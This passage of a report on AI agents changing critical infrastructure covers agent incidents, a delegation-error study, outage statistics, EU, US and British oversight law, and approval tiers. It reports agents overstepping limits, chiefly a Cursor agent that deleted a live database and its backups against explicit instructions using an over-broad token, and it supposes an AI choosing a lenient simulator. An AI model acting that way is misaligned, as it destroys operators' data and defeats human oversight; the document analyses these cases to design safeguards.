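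How much authority the agent should have depends on whether access was the whole problem. If it was, an engineer with the same permissions could have done the same damage, so AWS should restrict and double-check everyone, whatever tool they use. If the agent's judgement was also a problem, the agent should not have the same permissions as its user. Deleting and rebuilding is ordinary practice on a test system and often the quickest fix, but an experienced engineer would probably hesitate to do it to a service that customers were using. An agent that doesn't hesitate should need approval for deletions that its user may make alone.

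Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in its version, and the newspaper's sources are anonymous. Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use, which makes sense on either account.

### The sign-off rule that Amazon denies

In March 2026 the debate extended to Amazon's retail website, after a six-hour failure stopped shoppers from checking out. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note for an internal meeting, seen by the Financial Times, which described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their characteristics. The Financial Times also reported that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, according to Rogelberg's *‘Proceed with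 caution’* (2026).

Amazon calls the reports of new approval requirements false. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The internal documents suggest more concern. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the reference to AI-assisted changes was deleted before the meeting, and a CNBC report that the senior vice president in charge planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

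The rule is a poor precedent because it is in dispute. Amazon's version is more useful because it describes a failure of the advisory arrangement: an AI advised, a person decided, and the website was still disrupted. Amazon attributes the extent of the damage to systems that let the engineers' error spread further than it should have. If that is right, a limit on how far any one change can spread would have helped whether a person or an AI made the change.

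The reported rule would also have been a crude way to choose which changes need sign-off. It was based on the author's seniority and the use of AI, so a junior engineer's AI-assisted typo fix would have needed sign-off, but a senior engineer's plan to rebuild a service would not.

### How an agent came to delete a database

*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, a post in Alexey Grigorev's newsletter alexeyondata, shows in more detail how an agent can arrive at a disastrous choice. Grigorev describes using Claude Code to move a website to AWS on 26 February 2026. The agent worked through Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure and keeps a file listing what exists.

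1. Grigorev had left that file on his old computer. Terraform therefore treated his existing infrastructure as missing and began to build duplicates.
2. He noticed, stopped the agent, and told it to delete only the duplicates.
3. He copied over an archive from the old computer. Without his noticing, the agent unpacked it and replaced the current list with the old one, which included a live platform for online courses.
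4. The agent announced that it would have Terraform delete everything on the list, as a cleaner method. This looked logical to Grigorev, and he didn't stop it.

The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with its network and automatic backups. AWS found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

Deleting everything on the list would have been sensible if the list had contained only duplicates. Both the agent and the person watching it were wrong about what existed. A similar mistake could happen in the hall if a drawing showed the second water loop as spare when a tenant's racks depended on it. A reviewer who checked the agent's plan against the same drawing would approve the plan.

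Grigorev blames himself for relying on the agent too much. Earlier, it had advised him to keep the new website's infrastructure separate from the course platform's, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5–10 a month. The agent's advice was good, but it later made a terrible change to the shared setup. Grigorev now reviews every plan, runs the commands himself, and keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage.

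### Errors that build up over twenty steps

A large change takes many steps, and errors in carrying them out can spoil a sound plan. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this at Microsoft Research with 19 language models and real documents from 52 fields, including accounting and crystallography. They asked for edits that could be undone. For example, a model had to split a ledger into separate files by type of expense and then, in a new session, merge the files again in date order. A perfect model would recover the original. The researchers repeated this with ten pairs of edits and scored how closely the document still matched the original, with 100 for a perfect match:

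| Model | After 2 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |

The top three models lost 25% on average, and the full set of 19 lost 50%. Performance on a short trial predicted performance on a long task poorly. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two steps but 16 points apart after 20.

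The 25% in this result is the share of content lost, and the models in the main test had no tools. TechTarget's article on infrastructure agents misreports it as agents corrupting documents 25% of the time. When the researchers let four models read and write files and run code, the scores fell by another six points on average, and by three for GPT 5.4. Laban and colleagues describe their tools as basic, so a better-designed agent might score higher. Newer models may too, since GPT 4o, one of the oldest in the test, scored only 14.7 after 20 steps.

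The test measures how accurately models carry out edits, not whether they can judge if an edit is wise. It is therefore most relevant to the documents used to plan a change. An agent that repeatedly rewrites a plan for moving 400 servers could drop a server from the plan without warning. Conventional software can catch that by comparing the list of servers before and after each edit.

### When agents exceed their authority

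PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, lost its live database on 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, despite instructions not to run destructive commands unless explicitly asked. The volume held the live data and its backups.

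The agent broke its instructions but not its technical permissions. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The agent found a token on the user's computer that gave access to the entire account, and Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately. Deleting the same volume on Railway's dashboard would have left 48 hours to undo it. Railway recovered the data and has extended the 48-hour period to deletions made through the API. PocketOS's founder also attributed the deletion more to the surrounding systems than to the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*.

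A written instruction alone is therefore weak protection. The grid assistant that Mylonas and colleagues tested also waited for approval only because separate software forced it to.

Technical permissions are a stronger barrier, but only if people set them narrowly. Railway also offers tokens that cover a single project or one environment within it, and a token for the test environment alone would have kept the agent away from the live data. But Abdelwahab admits that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required. Amazon says the engineer's permissions in the Kiro case were also broader than expected.

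Hackread describes Claude Opus 4.6 as Anthropic's flagship model, so strong models can have this problem too. But a data centre's owner can't tell from one incident whether such an agent would break its instructions once in ten tasks or once in 10,000.

### From software to plant

None of these cases involved an AI that ran pumps or breakers. They are weak evidence about narrow plant controllers such as Google's cooling software, and they apply only partly to a language-model agent working in a plant.

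Press reports and post-mortems cover failures, not the times an agent left a database alone, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. Researchers test models in difficult or tempting situations to learn where they fail, so failure rates in these tests are usually higher than in routine work.

Some features of a plant make it safer than a cloud account. A mechanical relief valve opens at its set pressure whatever an agent does, and no access token can disable it. Heat and water also move slowly enough that people often have minutes to respond, whereas the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds.

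Other differences make a plant more dangerous. AWS and Railway could restore the lost databases from copies, but a seized compressor or a flooded room can't be restored that way. Programmers can also let an agent practise on a duplicate of their system, while few owners could build a second data hall for this.

Agents may also be worse at plant engineering than at software. In the test by Laban and colleagues, 17 of the 19 models scored at least 98 on Python code after 20 steps, but the best model reached 98 in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models did worse in niche fields and with ordinary prose. Valve schedules and maintenance procedures seem more like that material than like Python, so success at coding probably overstates how well an agent would handle them.

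### People and ordinary automation also fail

An agent's mistakes would matter less if people made as many. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that 92% of 220 respondents to the Uptime Institute's 2026 resiliency survey said human error had contributed at least slightly to their significant or worse outages over three years. About three in ten called it a major contributor. People also exceed their authority. The most common form of human error was staff failing to follow procedures, which 59% of those asked about human error named among their top causes.

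Configuration changes often cause problems. Among respondents who had suffered major network outages, 41% named configuration or change management failures as a common cause. Among those who had suffered major outages of IT systems and software, 51% did, and slightly more named faults in the software itself.

These figures don't show that people are worse than AI at making changes. People still make or supervise nearly all changes, so they would contribute to most outages even if they rarely made a mistake. According to the outage analysis, AI might reduce software and configuration errors or introduce new ones.

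Ordinary automation can fail badly too. In October 2025, an AWS outage lasted about fourteen and a half hours and disrupted services including Snapchat and Venmo. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to a defect in conventional software that manages the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. In that software, one program writes plans for directing traffic, and three copies of a second program apply them.

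One of these copies checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but it ran unusually late, and by the time it applied its plan, a newer one was in use. It overwrote the newer plan, and another copy then deleted the old plan as obsolete, which left DynamoDB without an address in that region. The automation couldn't repair the damage, so engineers had to restore the address themselves, which took until 2:25 the next morning. Failures in dependent systems continued into the afternoon.

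Every program followed its rules, and the result was far more disruptive than the Cost Explorer interruption. An owner who chooses conventional automation over AI still risks a bad large change. But AWS could reconstruct the sequence of events exactly, switch off the automation worldwide, and start removing the defect. After an agent makes a bad choice, engineers may be unable to reproduce it, and they have no single line of code to correct.

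The late check matters for agents too. Suppose that at 14:00, while the spare chiller is idle, the hall's engineer approves joining the loops. A technician then drains that chiller, and the agent opens the valve at 14:40. The engineer's approval was sound when she gave it, but it depended on the spare chiller being available.

### What comparison would settle it

Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That would be reassuring if Amazon had also given the share of changes that failed for people and for AI, but its public statements about the incidents didn't include those figures. Uptime's survey doesn't provide them either, because it counts outages but not successful changes.

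Failure rates for people and an AI can be compared fairly only when their changes are equally difficult. Suppose both fail at 10% of hard changes and 1% of easy ones. If people make 100 of each kind, they will have about 11 failures in 200 changes, or 5.5%. If managers give the AI ten hard changes and 190 easy ones, it will have about three failures, or 1.5%. The AI would look almost four times as reliable, even though people are just as reliable on each kind of change.

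A fair trial would avoid this by having engineers grade each change for difficulty and possible harm before anyone knows who will handle it. A random draw would then assign the change to a person or the AI. Other engineers would judge the plan without knowing who made it, and block it if it was dangerous. The trial would count changes that the AI escalated separately, because the AI could otherwise get a perfect score by passing every hard case to someone else. It would also keep a separate count of actions beyond the AI's authority. An agent that makes better choices than the staff but ignores its limits once a month is still unfit for the work, because every other safeguard depends on those limits.

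Such a trial would have to be large. If people got 2% of changes wrong and the AI 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 changes from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A site that makes 60 major changes a year would need 77 years to complete the trial. Fifty such sites together could complete it in about eighteen months, although the supplier might well have replaced the model by then.

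## Who is legally responsible, and what oversight the law requires

Even if an AI agent judges large changes well, some will go wrong, and someone will have to pay for the damage and explain it. People disagree about who that should be. Some think every significant operational change needs an identifiable person who answers for it, because an engineer who knows she will have to explain a burst pipe has a reason to look hard at any change that might burst it. Others think the company that runs a plant can answer for an autonomous system as it answers for a boiler. When a boiler explodes, nobody asks which employee approved that firing. The company pays for the damage, which gives it good reason to buy a better boiler.

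The two views are partly about different things. Compensation has to come from someone with money, usually a company, while an explanation has to come from someone who knew what was going on. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that delegating decisions to autonomous systems can blur responsibility among designers, operators, infrastructure owners and the system itself. An AI can't pay damages or lose its licence, so nobody bears whatever share of the blame is assigned to it.

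### When EU law treats an AI as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets its strictest operating rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) describes two routes into that class. One is for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts. The other, more relevant to a data hall, is for uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Point 2 of that annex covers "safety components" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity.

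Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes these components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition in July 2026, because legislators thought the old one might capture too much. The new wording, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, works like this:

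- Under Article 3, an AI component is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure endangers them.
- Under Article 6(1a), AI that people use only for non-safety aspects of performance, efficiency, automation or convenience is not a safety component.
- Under Article 6(1b), that exemption doesn't apply if the AI's failure would endanger health and safety.

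The supplier decides what its system is for, but under Article 6(1b) it can't avoid the rules just by calling a dangerous controller an "optimiser".

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) interprets the Act's classification rules but is not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft also came out before the Omnibus was final. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary, the draft treats software as high-risk only if it has a direct protective function and its operator is a "critical entity", a status that national authorities assign under a separate EU directive. The same software could therefore be high-risk in one data centre but not in another. Operators don't have to tell suppliers about their status, but they can ask for high-risk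 compliance in their purchasing terms.

An AI that only gives advice can still be classed as high-risk. One high-risk example listed by McCann FitzGerald is a system that detects anomalies in grid data to monitor critical functions such as load distribution. The European Commission describes that system as supporting decisions. But the Commission also gives the example of a tool that warns a grid control centre of a likely outage, which it does not consider high-risk because the warning is one precaution among several and operators decide what to do. The two systems are similar enough that a supplier of control-room software could reasonably be unsure whether its own product is high-risk.

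### A cooling optimiser and a power controller

Suppose the owner of the imaginary data hall is a critical entity, and an AI adjusts the chilled water between 16 °C and 20 °C to save energy. Because the AI's purpose is to improve performance, whether it is high-risk depends on what happens when it fails. If a separate safety layer can restore full cooling, a failure wastes electricity but endangers nobody, so the AI is probably not high-risk. The Commission's draft treats two similar cases the same way: predictive maintenance on a gas pipeline whose existing safety systems keep working independently, and grid optimisation where other systems handle the core safety functions.

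Without the safety layer, the answer is less clear. A failure could then ruin servers. Article 3 mentions danger to property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only "health and safety", so lawyers could argue about whether an overheated server is enough. The owner can avoid the argument by keeping the safety layer, which the hall should have anyway.

Another AI whose job is to cut power to the whole hall when it detects a fire would very likely be high-risk, because its purpose is to prevent harm and it closely resembles the Commission's fire alarm example.

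If the controller's job is to cut power when electricity is expensive, its purpose is economic. A mistaken cut would stop every tenant's work but wouldn't by itself physically hurt anyone. The controller might still be high-risk if the same circuit powered the smoke extraction, because its failure could then endanger people. Otherwise, an AI could probably make an operational change as significant as shutting down a hall full of customers without being high-risk, because the Act's category is about safety and the harm from many of the worst outages is financial.

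An AI that manages the temperature at which servers shut themselves down is easier to classify. The automatic shutdown performs a safety function, and controlling or supervising a system that does so is one of the draft's six safety functions.

### What the Act requires of human oversight

Article 14 is about design. The provider, meaning the company that develops a high-risk system or sells it under its own name, must make it possible for people to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The measures must fit the risk, the system's autonomy and its setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to:

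- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe state.

This list does not include advance approval. Article 14 does require it for remote biometric identification systems, generally forbidding anyone to act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it. The Act's drafters could have written a similar rule for infrastructure but did not. Sharma and Pursiainen also read the Act as allowing fully automated operation, with oversight measures that can include built-in constraints the system cannot override. A high-risk power controller could therefore act alone within fixed limits while a person monitors it.

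Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, which here is the hall's owner. The owner must follow the provider's instructions, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before using the system at their workplace. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a risk, and report serious incidents. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An owner who gave the job to a night guard with no power to stop the controller would break this rule, even if the controller never failed.

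These duties will apply to the infrastructure category from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. By then, one standard, on quality management, had been published, and the rest were still in development. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, so late standards won't postpone them again.

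Systems already in use before the date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although McCann FitzGerald notes that public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. A private owner who installs a power controller in November 2027 could in principle run it for twenty years without meeting Article 14. Agents built on language models are less likely to stay exempt for long, because suppliers often replace the models and a new model may count as a significant change in design.

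Providers and deployers of even an ordinary cooling optimiser already have a weaker duty to take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI. Since the Omnibus, they needn't guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.

### Binding and voluntary rules in the United States

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly limits the government's power to restrict computing, but one section covers infrastructure that AI controls. Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires the deployer to write a reasonable risk management policy if a "critical" AI system controls all or part of a critical infrastructure facility. The policy must take account of a recognised framework, such as the otherwise voluntary one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A plan the deployer has prepared under federal requirements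 also counts.

The statute requires the policy only after the company deploys the system, so the company can start running the system without one. It also doesn't require a human approver, an overseer or an off switch.

The Montana Legislature's *SB 212* was much stricter as introduced. It required deployers to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time, and to review and test a fallback plan every year. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that legislators removed the shutdown requirement before the bill passed. The removal matters because an operator can quickly show whether an off switch works, but may never put a written policy into practice.

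It is also unclear which systems the law covers. Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) defines a system as critical if it makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, but doesn't explain what makes a decision consequential. It excludes AI that performs a narrow procedural task, which might describe a cooling optimiser. It also excludes tools that answer questions or make recommendations in natural language under an acceptable use policy. A chatbot that advises the hall's engineer would probably be exempt, but an agent that opens the valve itself would be less likely to qualify for that exemption because it does more than inform her.

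Federal law requires power grid companies to follow reliability standards written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. One of them, PER-003, requires certified system operators in the positions that run the grid in real time. It doesn't address how much those operators may leave to software, and it doesn't cover the cooling or power distribution inside a customer's data hall.

The joint guidance of December 2025 on AI in operational technology covers human involvement in far more detail than either of these rules, but the law doesn't require operators to follow it. Even so, after an accident, an injured person's lawyer might well cite it as evidence of what a careful operator would have done.

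### Great Britain and the boiler

Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its general safety law treats AI much like other work equipment. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, employers must protect their workers, and other people their work affects, so far as is reasonably practicable. If an AI opened a valve and scalded a technician, the company would have to prove that it could not reasonably have done more, and prosecutors would not have to find the employee who approved the action.

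Under the same Act, designers and suppliers of work equipment have their own duties, employees must take reasonable care, and managers commit an offence if the company's breach happened with their consent or through their neglect. British law therefore combines the two views by holding the company responsible for the machine and individuals responsible for their own carelessness. But the Act protects people from injury, so it does not help a tenant who has only lost a week of computation.

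### Developer, integrator, operator and employee

Several parties have usually contributed by the time an AI agent does damage. At PocketOS, for example, the agent, the access token and the hosting company's interface all played a part. A sensible starting point is that each party should answer for what it controlled:

| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Training, testing and documentation | Defects, and known weaknesses that it didn't disclose |
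| Integrator who connects the model to the plant | Tools, permissions and safety layer | Access the task didn't need, or a missing safeguard |
| Operating company | Operating limits, maintenance and staffing | Bad limits, or reviewers without enough time |
| Approving employee | One decision, with the time and evidence available | Carelessness in making that decision |

Under the AI Act, an integrator that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk, for example by connecting it to the fire shutdown, becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The Omnibus specifies what the original provider must then give the integrator, including technical documentation, details of known failure modes and access for testing.

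The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A single sentence in the terms of use might be enough. A separate rule still requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. An integrator should settle that agreement before connecting the system to equipment such as a circuit breaker.

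These duties are owed to regulators and don't determine who pays for flooded servers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from December 2026, treats software as a product, so an injured technician could claim from the developer of a defective AI without proving negligence. The directive doesn't cover damage to property used only for professional purposes, which includes nearly everything in a data hall. The owner and tenants would therefore have to rely on contracts and insurance for most of their losses, and a small integrator may be unable to pay for a large outage even if its contract makes it liable.

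### The approver who takes the blame

One objection to naming a responsible person is that she may take the blame without having had real control. A company could have an engineer sign more AI proposals than she could judge and then, after an accident, blame her for approving the one she should have refused. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. This arrangement is worse than having no approver, because the company looks careful even though the engineer can't review the proposals carefully, and nobody fixes the process.

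In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Vasquez's inattention, but also Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers, and failure to guard against the complacency that automation encourages. Uber settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company with a crime, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

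Vasquez could have watched the road and braked, so her role as supervisor was not purely nominal. But Uber had assigned her to watch a machine that is nearly always right, a job that people do badly, and Uber, not Vasquez, could have redesigned that job.

People who want a named approver can reply that a company can assign authority, information and liability together. The hall's engineer would have the power to refuse a change, along with the independent evidence and time to review it properly. She would be liable only for errors that a careful engineer in her position would have caught. Article 26 of the AI Act requires part of this, namely competence, training, authority and support, but it sets no minimum time per decision and covers only high-risk systems.

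The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models uses a similar principle. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give those responsible suitable staff, money, information and computing resources. The code is voluntary and was not written for data halls, but the same division would work in one. The chief engineer could own the risk of joining the water loops, the shift team could monitor it, an engineer from another site could check the arrangements, and a director could oversee them all.

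Requiring a named engineer to sign off on changes works only if the company pays for the time to review them. That is realistic, and worth doing, for major changes, but not for routine adjustments to water temperature. The company should answer for the temperature limits it set, as it would for a boiler, rather than collect signatures from engineers who had no time to review each adjustment.

A human reviewer's liability should depend on how carefully she decided, not on how the change turned out, because even careful reviewers sometimes approve bad proposals. If only approvals put her career at risk, she would soon start refusing sound changes too.

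## How approval and escalation can be arranged

Engineers will refuse too many changes if they are held responsible for every bad outcome, and will approve too many if they have 300 proposals to sign in a shift. A site's owner can reduce both problems by deciding in advance who must approve which changes and what the AI does if nobody responds. Chemical and nuclear plants have used similar rules for decades.

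### Two rules for industrial changes

US workplace safety law has a rule for sites that handle large amounts of toxic, flammable or explosive chemicals. The text is in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. Employers must have a written procedure for management of change. Before anyone changes the chemicals, technology, equipment or operating procedures, it must address:

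- the technical basis for the change;
- its effect on safety and health;
- any modifications to operating procedures;
- the time the change needs;
- who has to authorise it.

The exception is a "replacement in kind", which satisfies the existing design specification. A technician can replace a worn valve with an identical one without this procedure, but not with one whose pressure rating is below the specification.

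Employers decide for themselves who authorises what. An advisory appendix suggests that one authorised person with a checklist may be enough for a minor, well-understood change. It suggests a formal hazard evaluation for a complex change, with approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments.

The nuclear rule determines when a plant needs outside consent. Under eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, a licensed plant must get a licence amendment from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before a change that alters the technical specifications in its licence or meets any of eight criteria. In simplified form, a change meets them if it would:

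- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident that the plant's safety analysis already covers, or in the likelihood or consequences of a malfunction in important equipment (four criteria);
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result (two criteria);
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that contain radioactive material;
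- depart from the method of evaluation behind the safety analysis.

A change that meets even one criterion requires an amendment, however much it improves safety elsewhere. If a change meets none, the plant's operator can make it without the commission's approval, but must record why no amendment was necessary and send the commission a summary at least every two years.

The rule gives no number for "more than minimal". In July 2026 the commission proposed letting plants use quantitative risk results to show that an increase is small enough, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). A timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) gives 29 December 2026 as the planned date for the final rule.

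### What carries over to an AI

Neither rule was written for AI or for an ordinary data hall, but both depend on what is being changed, regardless of who proposed it. An owner can therefore apply the same tests to proposals from an engineer and from an AI. The nature of the change seems a better basis for requiring approval than seniority and the use of AI, which were the reported grounds for the sign-off rule that Amazon denies.

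The test for new types of accident is especially useful. Joining the two water loops makes overheating less likely but allows one leak to drain both. A calculation of total risk might favour the change, perhaps correctly. The change would still need outside consent under the nuclear test, because nobody had analysed that kind of failure before.

An AI that can choose the simulator used to evaluate its proposal may find one in which the proposal looks safe. The owner should therefore approve the simulator first, and separately from any proposal that relies on it.

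Handing a job to an AI can itself be a change. The nuclear rule covers changes to how a function is controlled, and the chemical rule covers changes to technology and procedures. Under rules like these, letting an AI operate a valve that a technician used to turn would need a review even if the pipes stayed the same. A new version of the AI's model would probably need a review too. The new version could count as a replacement in kind only if it satisfied the design specification, and nobody can write a complete specification for how a language model should behave.

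Other parts of the nuclear rule are harder to adopt. Plants compare each change with a detailed safety analysis, and many data halls probably have nothing as thorough. Plants also decide for themselves which changes need consent, which is tolerable partly because they can lose their licence. An AI has no licence, so a person or separate software should decide which of its proposals need consent.

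### When review is worth its cost

The owner also has to decide which changes are worth reviewing. Let *p* be the chance that a proposal is harmful, *r* the chance that review catches a harmful proposal, and *L* the loss if a harmful proposal goes ahead. Let *c* be the cost of the review and *d* the cost of the delay.

Without review, the expected loss from a proposal is *p* × *L*. With review it is *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*, plus *c* + *d*. Review therefore pays when

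*p* × *r* × *L* > *c* + *d*

The figures in these two examples are invented:

| | Changing the water temperature | Switching the hall's power feed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the proposal is harmful (*p*) | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Chance that review catches it (*r*) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss if it goes ahead (*L*) | $20,000 | $5 million |
| Expected saving from review | $10 | $50,000 |
| Cost of review and delay (*c* + *d*) | $60 | $2,000 |

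Reviewing the temperature change wastes $50 on average, while reviewing the power switch saves $48,000. If *r* falls to 0.02, reviewing the power switch only breaks even. Even the tired testers in Anthropic's study did better than that, so a poor reviewer is probably still worth having for changes this expensive. Each increase of ten percentage points in the catch rate saves another $10,000 per proposal.

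Reviewers also reject sound proposals. If *f* is the share of harmless proposals that they refuse and *B* is the benefit of a sound change, the condition becomes

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c* + *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*

Suppose a sound power switch is worth $100,000 and the engineer wrongly refuses 5% of the sound ones. This adds $4,900 per proposal to the cost of review, or less if a refusal only delays the change. Review is still well worth its cost, and the AI's proposals are worth carrying out only because of it. Without review, 98% of proposals gain $100,000 and 2% lose $5 million, for an average loss of $2,000. The average with review is a gain of $41,100.

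Expected values are a poor guide to catastrophic losses. A certain loss of $5,000 has the same expected value as a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $5 million, but an owner with reserves of $4 million could cover only the first. With 60 changes a year that each carry the second risk, the chance of at least one $5 million loss within ten years is 45%. The estimate of *p* is also least reliable for rare disasters, because hardly anyone has a record of them. And if a change could kill a technician, a favourable expected value doesn't give the owner the right to take that risk.

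The nuclear criteria avoid these problems by leaving out the financial benefits of a change. The data hall's owner could also leave them out for any change that could kill someone or bankrupt the company, and use the formula for the rest.

### One proposal from request to record

The hall's owner could sort changes into four tiers:

| Tier | Example | Who must agree | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
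| Routine | Setting the water between 16 °C and 20 °C | Nobody each time, because the chief engineer has approved the range | The AI carries on within the range |
| Minor | Changing over to an identical pump | The shift engineer, using a checklist | The AI holds |
| Significant | Joining the water loops or switching the power feed | The chief engineer, after an independent check | The AI holds, and the request goes to her deputy |
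| Reserved | Raising the shutdown temperature or widening the AI's own limits | The chief engineer, the safety manager and any affected tenants | Nothing changes |

A change that isn't on the list counts as significant until a person decides otherwise. Only a person may propose a reserved change. Under the chemical safety rule, safety limits are part of a plant's formal safety information, and a modification significant enough to change that information requires a safety review before the plant restarts.

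Suppose the hall has ten rows of servers, and each row draws 80 kilowatts (kW). A switch on each row connects it to power feed A or feed B. All ten rows are on feed A when its transformer starts to run hot, and the AI proposes moving them to feed B.

The request should give the approver enough information to decide without asking the AI for more. The appendix to the chemical rule suggests a form that covers the change's purpose, technical basis, safety effects and approvals, and its duration if it is temporary. The AI should add the readings behind its diagnosis, the alternatives it rejected, and the way to undo the change. It should also list the conditions that must still hold when it makes the change.

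The next step is an independent check. The AI calculates that the ten rows will raise the load on feed B from 300 kW to 1,100 kW, within its capacity of 1,200 kW. Separate software, using its own meter readings, finds that the AI left out a chiller that starts on hot afternoons and draws another 150 kW from feed B. With the chiller running, the total would be 1,250 kW, which would overload the feed. Meanwhile, a technician measures the transformer's temperature by hand in case the AI's sensor is wrong.

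The request goes to the chief engineer because the site's list names her for this type of change. The AI can't choose a more lenient approver. She can refuse the change, approve it, or approve less than the AI asked for. Here she approves moving six rows, which brings feed B to 930 kW with the chiller running, of which 450 kW is other load. Her approval expires after four hours, or sooner if that other load rises above 500 kW. The shift team hears which rows will move before the move starts.

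Conventional software then carries out the change in stages, starting with a row whose work can safely restart. It switches that row to feed B, back to feed A, and then to feed B again, to test the rollback before more important work depends on it. If the readings stay normal for half an hour, the software moves two more rows, and later the last three. Before each stage, it checks that the engineer's conditions still hold.

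The rollback works only while feed A is available. Once technicians disconnect feed A's transformer for repair, the six rows can't be switched back, so the repair needs its own approval.

The record should include the request, the evidence the engineer saw, her decision and reasons, and the readings at each stage. If a change did not need outside consent, the record should also explain why, as the nuclear rule requires. Auditors could then sample the changes classed as minor and check whether any were significant.

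### Designs for software agents

Researchers and vendors have published designs for enforcing approvals in software. Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, describe one that manages access to network infrastructure across hundreds of data centres. They work at Microsoft. Their system has three tiers:

- Agents can read data and run diagnostics under standing permissions.
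- Configuration changes need elevated access, which lasts at most eight hours. An agent can make them only through a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that people have written, reviewed and tested.
- The riskiest changes to live systems need approval from several people for each operation. Agents cannot start this process, however good their record.

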